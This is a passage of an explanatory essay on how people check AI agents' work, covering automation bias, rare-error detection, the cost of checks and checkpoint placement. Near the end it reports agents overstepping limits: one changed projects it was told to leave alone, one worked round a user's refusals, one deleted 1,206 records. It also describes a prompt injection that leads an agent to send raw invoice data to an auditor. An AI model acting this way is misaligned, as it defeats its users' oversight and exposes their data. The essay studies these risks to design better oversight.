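All of these differences are uncertain because the study had so few participants. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in confidence in wrongly accepted answers runs from 0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations, and the interval for the time saved includes zero. An automatic version of the interface would also make annotation mistakes that the researchers avoided by writing the annotations themselves.

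The 54% is a rate for whole answers rather than single steps, and people may do worse in ordinary use. Many participants checked an answer by redoing the task themselves in the browser. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake, so they would want a quicker way to check.

### Correct sums from wrong inputs

In the last study, nine of the 12 participants checked the agent's arithmetic. Participants often confirmed something with a clear answer, such as a sum or whether a screenshot matched the text beside it, but missed an error elsewhere.

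Suppose the agent estimates a youth ticket at $20 when the real price is $28. It multiplies by four visits, gets $80 instead of $112, and adds this correctly to the cost of the other tickets. A user who checks the sums with a calculator will find that they are all right. Her check could catch a mistake in the addition but not the wrong ticket price, because she used the agent's $20 price in her own calculation.

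A user's overall detection rate depends on which kinds of error the agent makes. If 10% of the agent's errors are in its sums and 90% are in its inputs and assumptions, a user who catches 95% of the first kind and 20% of the second catches 27.5% of errors overall. She may think she catches far more than that, because she remembers the checks she does well.

People check sums because everything they need is on the screen, the answer is definite, and the check takes seconds. To check an input, they have to leave the trace and find the original source. Checking whether the agent searched thoroughly is harder still, because the trace contains nothing from websites it never opened. One participant, who trusted the agent to have searched completely, explained, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." All 12 participants thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at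 least one task, but suspecting a gap was not enough to identify what was missing.

### Opening the evidence and following the wrong answer

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results don't show how many of the participants who accepted a wrong answer had looked at the evidence against it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded which evidence participants opened. Engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault, and the students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and other readings before ordering a repair. Each reading was hidden until a student clicked on it and then appeared for ten seconds, so the log contained every reading the student had opened.

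In one of the group's earlier experiments with this simulation, from 2008, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. In another, 75% did. Most of those who followed it had not fully checked it. Students in the first experiment who had seen the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. But *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports that up to half of the people who followed wrong diagnoses in such studies had opened all the readings they needed to reject them.

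In the first of the 2012 experiments, 42 students worked with an aid and 14 worked without one. All had trained for several hours and passed a test. The researchers told the students with an aid that it would be highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly before getting one wrong.

On the last fault, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis. Working without one, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly, so it was not too hard for people with this training. On the earlier faults, the aid had raised accuracy to nearly 100%, compared with about 91% for students working alone.

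Eleven of the 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid's diagnosis was wrong, so their checking was complete by the usual measure of coverage. The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it went through them at their usual speed.

Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the readings without taking them in. To test this, they ran a second experiment with 88 students and stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then asked the student what the readings had shown.

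Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of these could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, but it was much lower than normal. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, without giving a clear reason. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

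Even if the invoice user neither skips the currency nor defers to the agent, she could still accept row 31. Her eyes might pass over the abbreviation for kronor while she checks the digits, and she might later insist that the invoice was in euros.

There is some evidence that people look at a step and miss its error, but it is limited, and the memory results depend on four people. The students were questioned after they had made their decision, so a student might have read the nitrogen flow correctly and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis. The timing in the earlier experiment makes misreading a more likely explanation, because someone who had noticed a contradiction would probably have slowed down.

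Seeing the aid fail affected students more than a long run of correct diagnoses did. Of the 44 students who had already seen it give a wrong diagnosis that day, two followed the final wrong one, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. Whether the aid had been right five or 20 times since the start, or since that failure, made no significant difference. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Both findings can be true if seeing a failure makes the bias less common without eliminating it.

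The benefit may also be limited to the kind of failure a person has experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of 24 participants discover during training that a diagnostic aid sometimes failed to raise an alarm. These participants later monitored for missed alarms more carefully, but they were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. A user whose agent once skipped an invoice might always count the rows afterward but still not check the currencies.

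### Why people miss rare errors

Half of the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study were wrong, while an agent that copies invoices might get one row in 50 wrong. Research on visual search suggests that people are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. In a typical experiment, participants report whether each screen contains a target, such as a letter T among Ls. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original result, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the screens contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect with baggage scans, mammograms and driving hazards.

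Fewer errors still go unnoticed when the agent is more reliable. At the rates in that experiment, a person checking 1,000 items would overlook 35 errors if 500 items were wrong, and three if ten were wrong. But because she misses a larger share of errors when they are rare, better automation helps less than it would if her detection rate stayed the same.

Psychologists explain missed targets with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence the person needs before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion became much stricter, but their sensitivity showed no reliable change.

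A stricter criterion, which means requiring more evidence before flagging a row, can be sensible. Suppose a checker misses 7% of wrong rows and flags 7% of correct ones. If she adopts a stricter criterion and misses 30% of wrong rows, the standard model of these decisions predicts that she will flag only 0.8% of correct ones. In 1,000 rows with ten errors, she would raise about eight false alarms instead of 69, but miss three errors instead of about one. The change is worthwhile unless a missed error does more than about 27 times as much harm as a false alarm, which it easily could if the rows are payments.

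People who rarely find errors also tend to stop looking sooner. A user who has seen hundreds of correct rows might compare the supplier and the amount in the next one, then move on before she reaches the currency, where the error is.

Another possibility is that people's minds wander when nothing happens. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people each search 1,420 screens for a T. Targets appeared on 10% of screens for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. They were less accurate when they had been thinking about something else, and in most analyses mind wandering explained much of the difference between rare and common targets.

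Dewis and colleagues don't attribute the whole effect to mind wandering. People searching for rare targets reported more of it, but the difference was clear only on screens that contained a target. If long runs of empty screens make people's minds wander, the difference should have been clear on empty screens too. The study also measured mind wandering without manipulating it, so the results can't establish how many misses mind wandering caused.

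It is uncertain how strongly this applies to someone checking an agent. Participants in many of these experiments learn after every screen whether they were right, which repeatedly confirms that targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in the criterion when people received such feedback. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), 106 people who received feedback missed more targets when 20% of screens contained one than when 80% did. Another 98 people did the same task without feedback and showed no reliable difference in misses, but they reported more targets that were not there when targets were rare, perhaps because they suspected they were missing some.

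The invoice user is closer to the group without feedback, since she seldom finds out about errors she missed. Her task is also more like deciding whether two things match than searching for a letter. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which people compared photographs of unfamiliar faces. Participants missed a larger share of the mismatches when mismatches were rare, but only if they received feedback. Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback and still found that people missed rare targets more often. Their targets were rarer than Cox's, which may explain the disagreement.

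The published size of the effect is probably also too large. Caruso and colleagues found that smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a common sign that journals have published striking results more readily than dull ones. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria had usable data. The evidence suggests that rarity can lower a person's detection rate, but not that people checking spreadsheets will show the same rise from 7% to 30%.

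Professional experience does not clearly protect people from missing rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers. The targets people have recently found seem to matter more. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) added searches with known targets and told participants whether they had been right. Participants then missed fewer rare targets, but mainly when those targets were the same kind as the added ones. When they searched for both Ts and Os, practice with one letter helped them much less with the other.

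The wording of the question may matter too. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports experiments in which people picked the item most similar to a target on every screen, whether or not a target was there, and the low-prevalence effect shrank greatly. People can't get used to answering "nothing here" when every screen requires a choice.

### When the checker can't recognise an error

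In the cases so far, the people checking could have recognised the error if they had looked carefully enough. Sometimes, though, they lack the knowledge to tell a wrong step from a right one. Inspecting the step then gives them no information about whether it is correct, however long they spend on it.

Suppose the agent also assigns each invoice to a tax category and gets 10% of the categories wrong. An experienced bookkeeper flags 80% of the wrong categories and 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 invoices, she passes 20 of the 100 wrong categories and 855 of the 900 right ones. Of the categories she passes, 2.3% are wrong, down from 10% before her inspection.

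A new colleague who doesn't know the tax rules reads the same invoices and passes them all. Of the categories he passes, 10% are wrong, the same as before he looked. If he queries one in five at random to be careful, he passes 80 wrong categories and 720 right ones, which is still 10% wrong. More generally, an inspection multiplies the odds that a passed step is wrong by (1 − d)/(1 − f), where d is the share of wrong steps the inspector flags and f is the share of right steps the inspector flags. When d and f are equal, the odds don't change.

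A log would record that the colleague opened every invoice, which is 100% coverage, but he may miss errors that require knowledge of tax to recognize. Developers who approve code in a language they barely know are in much the same position. The colleague can still catch errors that require no knowledge of tax, such as a wrong amount, so his competence as a checker depends on the kind of error.

People can miss an error because they lack an ordinary piece of knowledge. The Seattle Aquarium offered different prices to Washington state residents, who had to tick a box on its website to get them. The agent left the box unticked, and only two of the 12 participants noticed that it had assumed they lived elsewhere. One noticed because the agent asked, and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment. A user who has never heard of resident prices has no reason to look for them,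 and the ordinary price would not look wrong.

Reading the agent's explanation may not make up for a person's missing knowledge. If the new colleague learns the tax rule from the agent's note beside the category, he can check only that the category agrees with the note. A participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study of summaries made a similar complaint about citations: "We can only validate by the path they go through." To find an error in that path, a person needs to consult another source or already know enough to doubt it.

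## How much checking is enough

The invoice user's last premise was that the remaining risk is acceptable. To judge that, she needs some idea of how much checking the work deserves. Researchers who study complacency have long disagreed about how to set this standard.

### Complacent compared with what?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that nobody could call an operator complacent without first specifying the best rate of monitoring. An operator with several displays can't watch them all at once, so she will miss some failures however well she divides her attention. If each fault on one gauge shows for ten seconds and she looks at that gauge every 15 seconds, she will miss about a third of the faults. She isn't complacent if 15 seconds is the best interval given her other work, even though she misses those faults.

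*Complacency*, an article from the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes the same two researchers as saying that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". An office could create this problem by giving a clerk ten minutes to approve 400 rows, because the office has then largely chosen her rate of checking.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey answer that experimenters can build a standard into the task. In the simulated space capsule, for example, verifying a diagnosis requires a particular set of readings, and a student who opens fewer has not fully verified it. This standard defines a complete check but doesn't establish whether one is worth the effort. After 18 correct diagnoses, a student with other work to do might reasonably open fewer readings, although the researchers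 had warned these students to check.

The flight-simulation experiments suggest another reply, that better monitoring was possible. With the same three tasks, people whose automation varied in reliability caught more failures than people whose automation had constant reliability. But this comparison alone can't show that better monitoring was worth any attention it took from the joystick and the fuel tanks.

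In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), Bagheri and Jamieson tried to calculate a standard for how much checking is enough. Their model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation, so researchers can compare participants' behavior with the best strategy, the one with the lowest penalty. That strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to earlier data, participants with constant, highly reliable automation used strategies with higher penalties, a possible sign of complacency, but became more efficient over time. People who were growing complacent should have moved further from the best strategy. The result makes complacency harder to prove, but it depends on the model's penalties and so doesn't rule complacency out.

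Aerossurance also describes a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety specialist, to replace the word "complacency" with two ideas: how people perceive a risk and how much risk they tolerate. Before a near miss at Bessacarr in 2015, British track workers had walked back from their site along a line open to trains without incident, so they assumed they could safely do it again after lunch. They seem to have misjudged the risk. Someone who knew the odds and walked anyway would have tolerated a risk that others might refuse. In the invoice user's argument, premises (1) to (4) are about the size of the risk, and premise (5) is about tolerating it.

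### How often to look at a dial

Engineers studied optimal monitoring long before the dispute over complacency. In 1964, John Senders proposed that how often a person needs to look at a dial depends on how fast its pointer moves. The idea comes from a theorem in communications engineering that reconstructing a signal requires sampling it at least twice per cycle of its fastest fluctuation. If a pointer's fastest swing takes two seconds, the observer should look about once a second, but if it takes 20 seconds, one look every ten seconds is enough.

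Senders' model covers how to keep track of a dial, but not whether doing so is worth the effort. In 1970, Thomas Sheridan added a way to weigh the benefit of looking against the effort it takes. A supervisor looks at a process, adjusts the controls based on what she sees, and then waits. Looking too often wastes effort, but if she waits too long, her information goes out of date and the controls no longer suit the process. Before each look, she can estimate how much fresh information is likely to improve her decision, and look only when the improvement is worth the effort.

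Suppose each look costs $1, and out-of-date information causes losses at a rate that starts at zero after each look and rises by 2 cents a minute with every minute that passes. Looking every ten minutes costs 10 cents a minute, and out-of-date information costs another 10 cents a minute on average, for a total of 20. Looking every five minutes or every 20 minutes raises the total to 25 cents a minute. If each look cost $4, the best interval would double from ten minutes to 20.

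People sometimes check too often. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, had participants predict a randomly changing signal and penalized them both for sampling it and for wrong predictions. Participants tended to avoid long intervals between samples even when these were optimal. A user who inspects every row of a very reliable agent's output may be making the same mistake.

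Unlike a dial, an agent's finished spreadsheet doesn't change between looks, so the user has to decide which items to inspect rather than how often to look. She can still weigh the same tradeoffs.

### When a check pays for itself

A check prevents a loss only if the step is wrong and the person checking notices the error. Its expected saving is therefore p × d × L, where p is the chance that the step is wrong, d is the chance that she notices the error, and L is the loss she would prevent. She should check the step when this saving is greater than c, the cost of the check.

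Assume that a wrong row costs the firm $200, the user notices 60% of errors, and checking a row costs $1 of her time. If the agent gets 1% of rows wrong, a check is worth 0.01 × 0.6 × $200, or $1.20, which is more than it costs. If the agent gets 0.5% wrong, a check is worth only 60 cents, which is less than it costs. The break-even error rate is 1/(0.6 × 200), or about 0.83%.

With these figures, the user can test whether she was right to stop after five rows. At an error rate of 2%, the expected loss from the 35 unseen rows is $140. Checking them would cost $35 and prevent $84 of that loss, so she stopped too soon. At 0.5%, the expected loss is $35, and checking would still cost $35 but prevent only $21 of it. She would then be right to approve the rest, even though there is a 16% chance that at least one unseen row is wrong.

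If all 40 rows are equally likely to be wrong and equally costly, the rule implies checking either all of them or none. Checking only some makes sense if the rows differ, if the user gets slower or less accurate as she goes on, or if she learns something about the rest from the first few checks. The value of a check can vary widely between rows. If the loss from an error and the chance of catching it are the same for both, checking a foreign invoice with a 10% chance of error is worth $12, while checking a routine one with a 0.2% chance is worth 24 cents.

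Finding an error also doesn't guarantee that the person can fix it. The three people who noticed the guessed aquarium ticket price, for example, never found the right answer. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which workers who hand tasks to AI redo a task when they detect an error, and succeed only with some probability. If the invoice user corrects three-quarters of the errors she finds, the value of her check falls from $1.20 to 90 cents, and it is no longer worth doing.

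The same model allows for several checks, each with its own chance of catching the error. Two independent checks that each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84%, but the second is worth less than the first. If a row with a 1% error rate passes one check, the chance that the row is wrong falls to about 0.4%, so another check is worth 48 cents. It is worth even less if the user would overlook the same thing twice.

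False alarms also reduce the value of a check. If the user queries 5% of correct rows and each query wastes $3, false alarms add about 15 cents to the average cost of a check. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), which analyses cheap and expensive ways to verify a language model's reasoning, finds a trade-off among wrong acceptances, wrong rejections and the number of expensive checks. Reducing both kinds of mistake may require more of the expensive checks.

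A poor checker can make the work worse. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models AI workers that vote on an answer and a verifier that can overrule them. In one version, the verifier is wrong in 2% of ordinary cases but always wrong in the 10% of cases where the workers share a failure. Checking every case left 11.80% of answers wrong, slightly more than the 11.57% with no checking. Checking only the closest votes, about 8% of cases, reduced errors to 10.39%. A person who misunderstood a tax rule would have a similar effect if she kept "correcting" rows to match it.

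The rule also leaves out a third option, doing the work by hand. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that a tool is worth using even with full review if checking takes much less work than producing the output, as when the tool copies fields from documents. If checking takes nearly as much work as making the decision, full review removes most of the benefit. The user may then do better to keep the task than to delegate it and hope a few checks are enough.

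### How long to spend on each check

So far, each check has taken a fixed amount of time and had a fixed chance of catching an error, but people can usually find more errors by looking longer. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this as a search. If the draft contains an error and the average time to find it is κ minutes, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Each further minute is less likely to reveal the error than the one before, so the worker should stop when the chance of finding it in the next minute no longer justifies spending that minute.

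In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and a missed error later takes up 600 minutes of someone's time. Checking is worthwhile until the chance that an error remains falls below 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. A worker should therefore spend about 12 minutes checking each draft if 10% of drafts are wrong, but only about 50 seconds if 1% are.

In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still contain an error when she finishes. A more accurate agent speeds up the work but doesn't reduce the final error rate, because the worker checks less. The final work becomes more accurate only once the agent's error rate falls below 0.85%, when the best choice is not to check. This exact result depends on the search formula and did not hold when Lijo tried other detection curves.

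Lijo's model also shows why it is worse to trust an agent too much than too little. A worker who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of work per draft but causes so many extra errors that the total loss is 33.5 minutes. If she thinks the rate is ten times its true value, she loses only about seven minutes. These figures apply when the agent makes enough errors that even the overconfident worker does some checking.

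When someone checks too little, other people may have to deal with the errors. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same draft with two wrong figures. One checks it against company filings and finishes in 34 minutes, while the other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. Judged only on time, the second analyst does better, but somebody else has to find and repair the errors. The invoice user would likewise underestimate the loss if she left out the accounts office's costs.

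Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs with nine figures each. Given the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but it switched abruptly between checking and not checking near the break-even point. Given a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The reviewer's instructions included explicit costs, which most people checking an agent don't have, so the experiment tests the model's logic rather than human behaviour.

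### When nobody can undo the mistake

The loss in the rule depends on what happens after the current check misses an error. Suppose the spreadsheet is a draft budget, and a colleague will later catch 90% of the errors and fix each for $10. The average loss from missing an error now is 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $200, or $29, so the check that was worth $1.20 is worth 17 cents. If the firm instead pays bills directly from the spreadsheet, nobody will catch the error before the money goes out, and the loss stays at $200.

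If a mistake in a payee's bank details would send $20,000 to a stranger who won't return it, a $1 check that catches 60% of such mistakes is worth making on every row, even if only one row in 10,000 is wrong. The check must come before the payment, because checking afterwards can only help explain the loss.

A long record of success doesn't help much in such cases. To support an error rate below one in 10,000 at 95% confidence, the user would need almost 30,000 checks in a row that found no error, even if she noticed every error. That would take her 62 years at 40 invoices a month. Zhou and colleagues recommend mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. The cost rule leads to the same recommendation when the check is quick and the action is irreversible, because nobody could know the error rate well enough to justify skipping the check.

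For the largest losses, expected loss isn't a good enough guide. A 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $2 million has an expected loss of $20. A large bank can treat it much like a $20 cost because it makes many such decisions and can survive the occasional loss. A small firm that would close after losing $2 million may sensibly pay much more than $20 to prevent it.

### When nobody knows the error rate

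The invoice user has no published error rate for her agent. She can estimate it from random checks, but showing that the rate is low takes far more checks than most people make. To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of rows are wrong, she would need to check 299 random rows without finding an error. If 1% of rows were wrong, the chance of that result would be 0.99^299, or just under 5%. At five rows a month, the checks would take about five years, and the software company would probably have replaced the model by then.

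The number rises further if she misses errors. If she catches 60% of the errors in the rows she checks, and the agent gets 1% of rows wrong, she would find an error in only 0.6% of her checks.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed if she notices every error | Clean checks needed if she notices 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

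The 299 checks support her claim only if they reveal no errors. If they reveal one, she needs 473 checks in total, with no further errors, to support it.

If exactly one of the current 40 rows is wrong, her chance of opening it equals the share of rows she opens, so she needs to open 38 for a 95% chance. If four rows are wrong, opening 21 at random gives her a 95% chance of opening at least one of them. She may still miss the error in a wrong row she opens.

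She can still make a sensible decision with less than 95% confidence, because the cost rule uses the average error rate she should expect, given everything she knows. Suppose she initially expects 2% of rows to be wrong and gives that estimate about as much weight as experience with 50 rows. If her checks catch 60% of errors, about 120 clean checks would bring her expected rate down to 0.83%, below which a $1 check isn't worth its cost. Ruling out a rate that high at 95% confidence would take 598 clean checks. About 120 are enough if she only wants to keep costs down, but an auditor who has to certify the agent may need 598.

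A reviewer's detection rate is easier to estimate than the agent's error rate. An organisation can plant known errors among ordinary cases and count how many she finds. If she finds 60 of 100, her true rate is probably between about 50% and 70%, which puts the break-even error rate for a $1 check between 0.71% and 1%. This uncertainty matters much less than not knowing whether the agent gets 0.1% or 5% of rows wrong.

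*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) warns that testing reviewers with planted errors measures only how well they catch the kinds of error the organisation plants. The test should therefore include the kinds of error that matter, in cases the reviewer hasn't seen before. It should also count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejected every item would otherwise get a perfect score.

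### Choosing checkpoints in a chain

The cost rule treats each step separately. When steps depend on earlier ones, an early check can also keep the agent from building on a mistake. To decide where to put checkpoints, Zhou and colleagues modelled the sequence they had seen people follow: confirm the result, diagnose the error, correct it and have the agent redo the work.

In the model, the work after each step is either correct or incorrect, and it is correct only if every step so far has been right. Two more states represent the start of the task and its verified end, so a five-step task has 12 states. After each step, the system can let the agent continue or ask the user to verify the work. The state is hidden until the user checks, but the system can calculate the chance that the work is still correct by multiplying the success rates of the steps since the last check.

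The model measures everything by the time it takes the user and the agent. Confirming means comparing the current screenshot with the list of actions. If something is wrong, the user diagnoses it by going back to the last verified state and inspecting each later step until she reaches the first error. She then tells the agent how to correct that step, and the agent redoes it and the steps after it.

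Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and the next checkpoint comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is:

T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m−1)]

P(i, j) is the chance that all the steps between the two checks are right, and F(m) is the chance that the first error is at step m. The sum covers every step m from i+1 to j. V is the shortest expected time from a given point to the end that the system can achieve by choosing the later checkpoints. The user always spends time on the confirmation. If the work is correct, she continues from step j, and if it isn't, she also spends time on the repair and continues from just before the first error.

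The calculation works backwards from the end of the task, where V is zero because a final check has confirmed everything. Zhou and colleagues leave out correction time when choosing checkpoints, because the user has to correct every error wherever she finds it.

Their example has five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming, diagnosing and redoing each take one unit of time per step or check. If only the last step remains, the user spends one unit confirming it. There is a 15% chance that it is wrong, in which case she spends two more units diagnosing and redoing it, then has to confirm it again. The expected time is therefore V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4)), which gives about 1.53 units.

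Working back to the beginning puts the first checkpoint after step 2 and the next after step 5. The expected time is 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 for checking after every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. The first two steps get their own checkpoint because the chance that both are right is only 49%. The chance that the last three are all right is higher, at 65%, so the agent can do them without stopping.

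Zhou and colleagues list 2, 3 and 5 as the best next checkpoints for starting points 1, 2 and 3, respectively. They describe a starting point as a state the user has already verified, but the equation gives these checkpoints only if the starting point is the next step to carry out. On that reading, the checkpoint after step 3 is for a user who has found an error in step 2 and has to resume from that step.

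### What happened when people used the checkpoints

Zhou and colleagues then compared these checkpoints with a single confirmation at the end. They recruited 48 people from a university community for sessions of about 15 minutes. Each person supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played Overcooked, and tried both formats for each task. The researchers set the agent's speed and errors in advance, drawing the errors from failures of real agents, such as not replacing an out-of-stock item.

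With intermediate checkpoints, participants' average completion time fell 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. They spent more time confirming but less time diagnosing errors and waiting for the agent to redo its work. Each confirmation was 38% shorter because participants had to consider only the latest steps. Completion time fell 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing.

The benefit of checkpoints depended heavily on where the error was. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, they added 4.5%, because the earlier confirmations had found nothing and there was little work left to redo.

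Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checkpoints, seven preferred confirming at the end and two had no preference. Most disagreed that the checkpoints had disrupted their work. Preferences depended on the task. One participant wanted frequent checks for planning a trip but only a final one for adding groceries to a cart, even though agents often failed at shopping.

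These results are good evidence that a few well-timed checks can be better than one at the end, but the average saving would probably be smaller with a more reliable agent. Each participant did only one trial without an error, in one of the two formats, so the paired comparison behind the 13.5% covers only tasks with an error. If an agent gets 99% of its steps right, only about 11% of its 12-step tasks will contain an error. In the other 89%, intermediate checks would only add time.

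The comparison also doesn't show how much the model contributed. Checkpoints at regular intervals, or a single check near the beginning, might have worked about as well, but the experiment didn't include either.

### What the checkpoint model assumes

The model assumes that an error makes every later state incorrect. This is true of a trip planned around the wrong date, but not of the invoice batch, where the user can correct a row as easily after the agent finishes as halfway through. She therefore gains little from stopping the agent early, unless it has misunderstood something that affects many rows. The assumption also fails when an agent notices and fixes its own mistake, as many of the software agents in the earlier study did. A checkpoint can then interrupt the agent over a problem it would soon have solved.

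The model also assumes that a user who looks at an incorrect state always recognises it. But she might approve a wrong date at the first checkpoint. If the final booking then looks wrong, she will search only the steps after the last state she verified, and she won't find the cause there. The shorter confirmations in the experiment carry the same risk, because checking just the latest steps is safe only if the earlier ones were correct.

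Another assumption is that a minute the agent spends redoing work is as bad for the user as a minute she spends on the task herself. Users spent much of the experiment waiting, since execution took 78% of the total time, confirmation 13% and diagnosis 9%. But many people want to leave an agent running while they do something else. If the time spent redoing work didn't matter to the user in the five-step example, the same equation would put the only checkpoint at the end. The user would still have to be sure that the agent did nothing irreversible before then.

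Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes can do more than waste time. A wrong flight can mean rebooking fees, a wrong email can embarrass the sender, and a deleted file may be gone for good. They suggest adding these consequences to the model, which would move the checkpoints towards the steps just before serious harm, even if those steps come late and usually go well.

### Checking early and then less often

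Several of Zhou and colleagues' participants wanted to see more of the agent's work at first and less as they came to trust it. One compared the agent to a new employee, who should show intermediate steps until they have done the job correctly several times. The model can represent this by starting with low estimates of the agent's accuracy and raising them as evidence comes in, but the experiment didn't test this because it used fixed estimates.

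Within a single task, checking the early steps and trusting the rest is efficient when early mistakes are common and spoil a lot of later work. Someone booking a trip should confirm the dates before the agent buys anything, and someone who delegates a long analysis should make sure the agent has understood the question. In a batch, early checks mainly help catch a misunderstanding that affects every row.

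Tapering off the checks works badly when the riskiest items come late, as when the foreign invoices are at the bottom of the pile. It is also a mistake if the last step sends money, however well the earlier steps went. And if the agent becomes less accurate as its errors accumulate, she will be checking less often when checks are more useful.

A user can reasonably check less as she gathers evidence that the agent is reliable, but if she stops completely, she can't notice a change. Suppose an update raises the agent's error rate from 0.5% to 5%, so an average batch of 40 rows contains two errors, which together cost the firm $400. If she still checks five random rows a month and notices 60% of the errors in them, she has a 14% chance of finding an error each month and will take about seven months on average to find the first. Checking ten rows shortens the wait to about four months and costs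 another $5 a month.

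## Approving an action and verifying it

When the invoice user approves the spreadsheet, she permits the agent to send the total to the accounts office. Her click also leaves a record and makes her answerable for the total, even if she hasn't opened any of the invoices.

An approval log can be accurate and still show little about what was checked. Suppose an employee approves a total after comparing only five of 40 rows. An auditor reading the log a year later would learn who approved the total and when, but not how few rows the employee had compared. If the employee's manager had left her no time to check more, the log would look much the same, and it would list her name rather than the manager's.

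One click can also permit more than the action on the screen. Claude Code offers a "don't ask again" option for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. Someone who chooses this option approves every later command it covers without seeing them. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either chosen it or used a mode that skips permission prompts.

Refusing an action may achieve less than the user expects. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and tried a different approach. The programmer couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the refusals. Another programmer gave an agent permission to edit a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and it changed others too.

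### Acceptable steps, unacceptable total

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an external auditor. Hidden instructions in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

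Suppose the user has to approve every action. She lets the agent open the invoices, read the notes, write a file and email it to the auditor, because the job requires each step. Each request looks acceptable by itself, but together they send the auditor exactly what she said to leave out. Reviewing every action would not have prevented this if she judged each request separately, because the problem lies in the connection between the file being emailed and the rows the agent copied earlier.

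The same thing can happen without an attacker. A user who is happy to approve any purchase under €50 might approve 20 purchases of €45 in a week and find she has spent €900 on something she would never have bought for that price.

It is reasonable to hold a user responsible for consequences she could have foreseen from what the prompts showed her. In the auditor case, the prompt left out where the file came from, so much of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the prompt and whoever planted the instructions. She is more responsible if she had a full log and ignored it, although she would still have had to work out which earlier steps mattered.

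Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that this gap is built into current agents. People authorise a task in ordinary language, but the software asks permission for single operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. A record could contain 47 approvals without showing what they would lead to together. Huang's main example is an agent made by the company Replit, which deleted 1,206 executives' records on the ninth day of building a prototype. That example fits the argument less well than the auditor case, because deleting the records was unacceptable by itself and a clear prompt just before the deletion might have prevented it.

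Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts help. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which would have broken the user's original instructions. Some violations were visible in the request itself, while others depended on earlier steps. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
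|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
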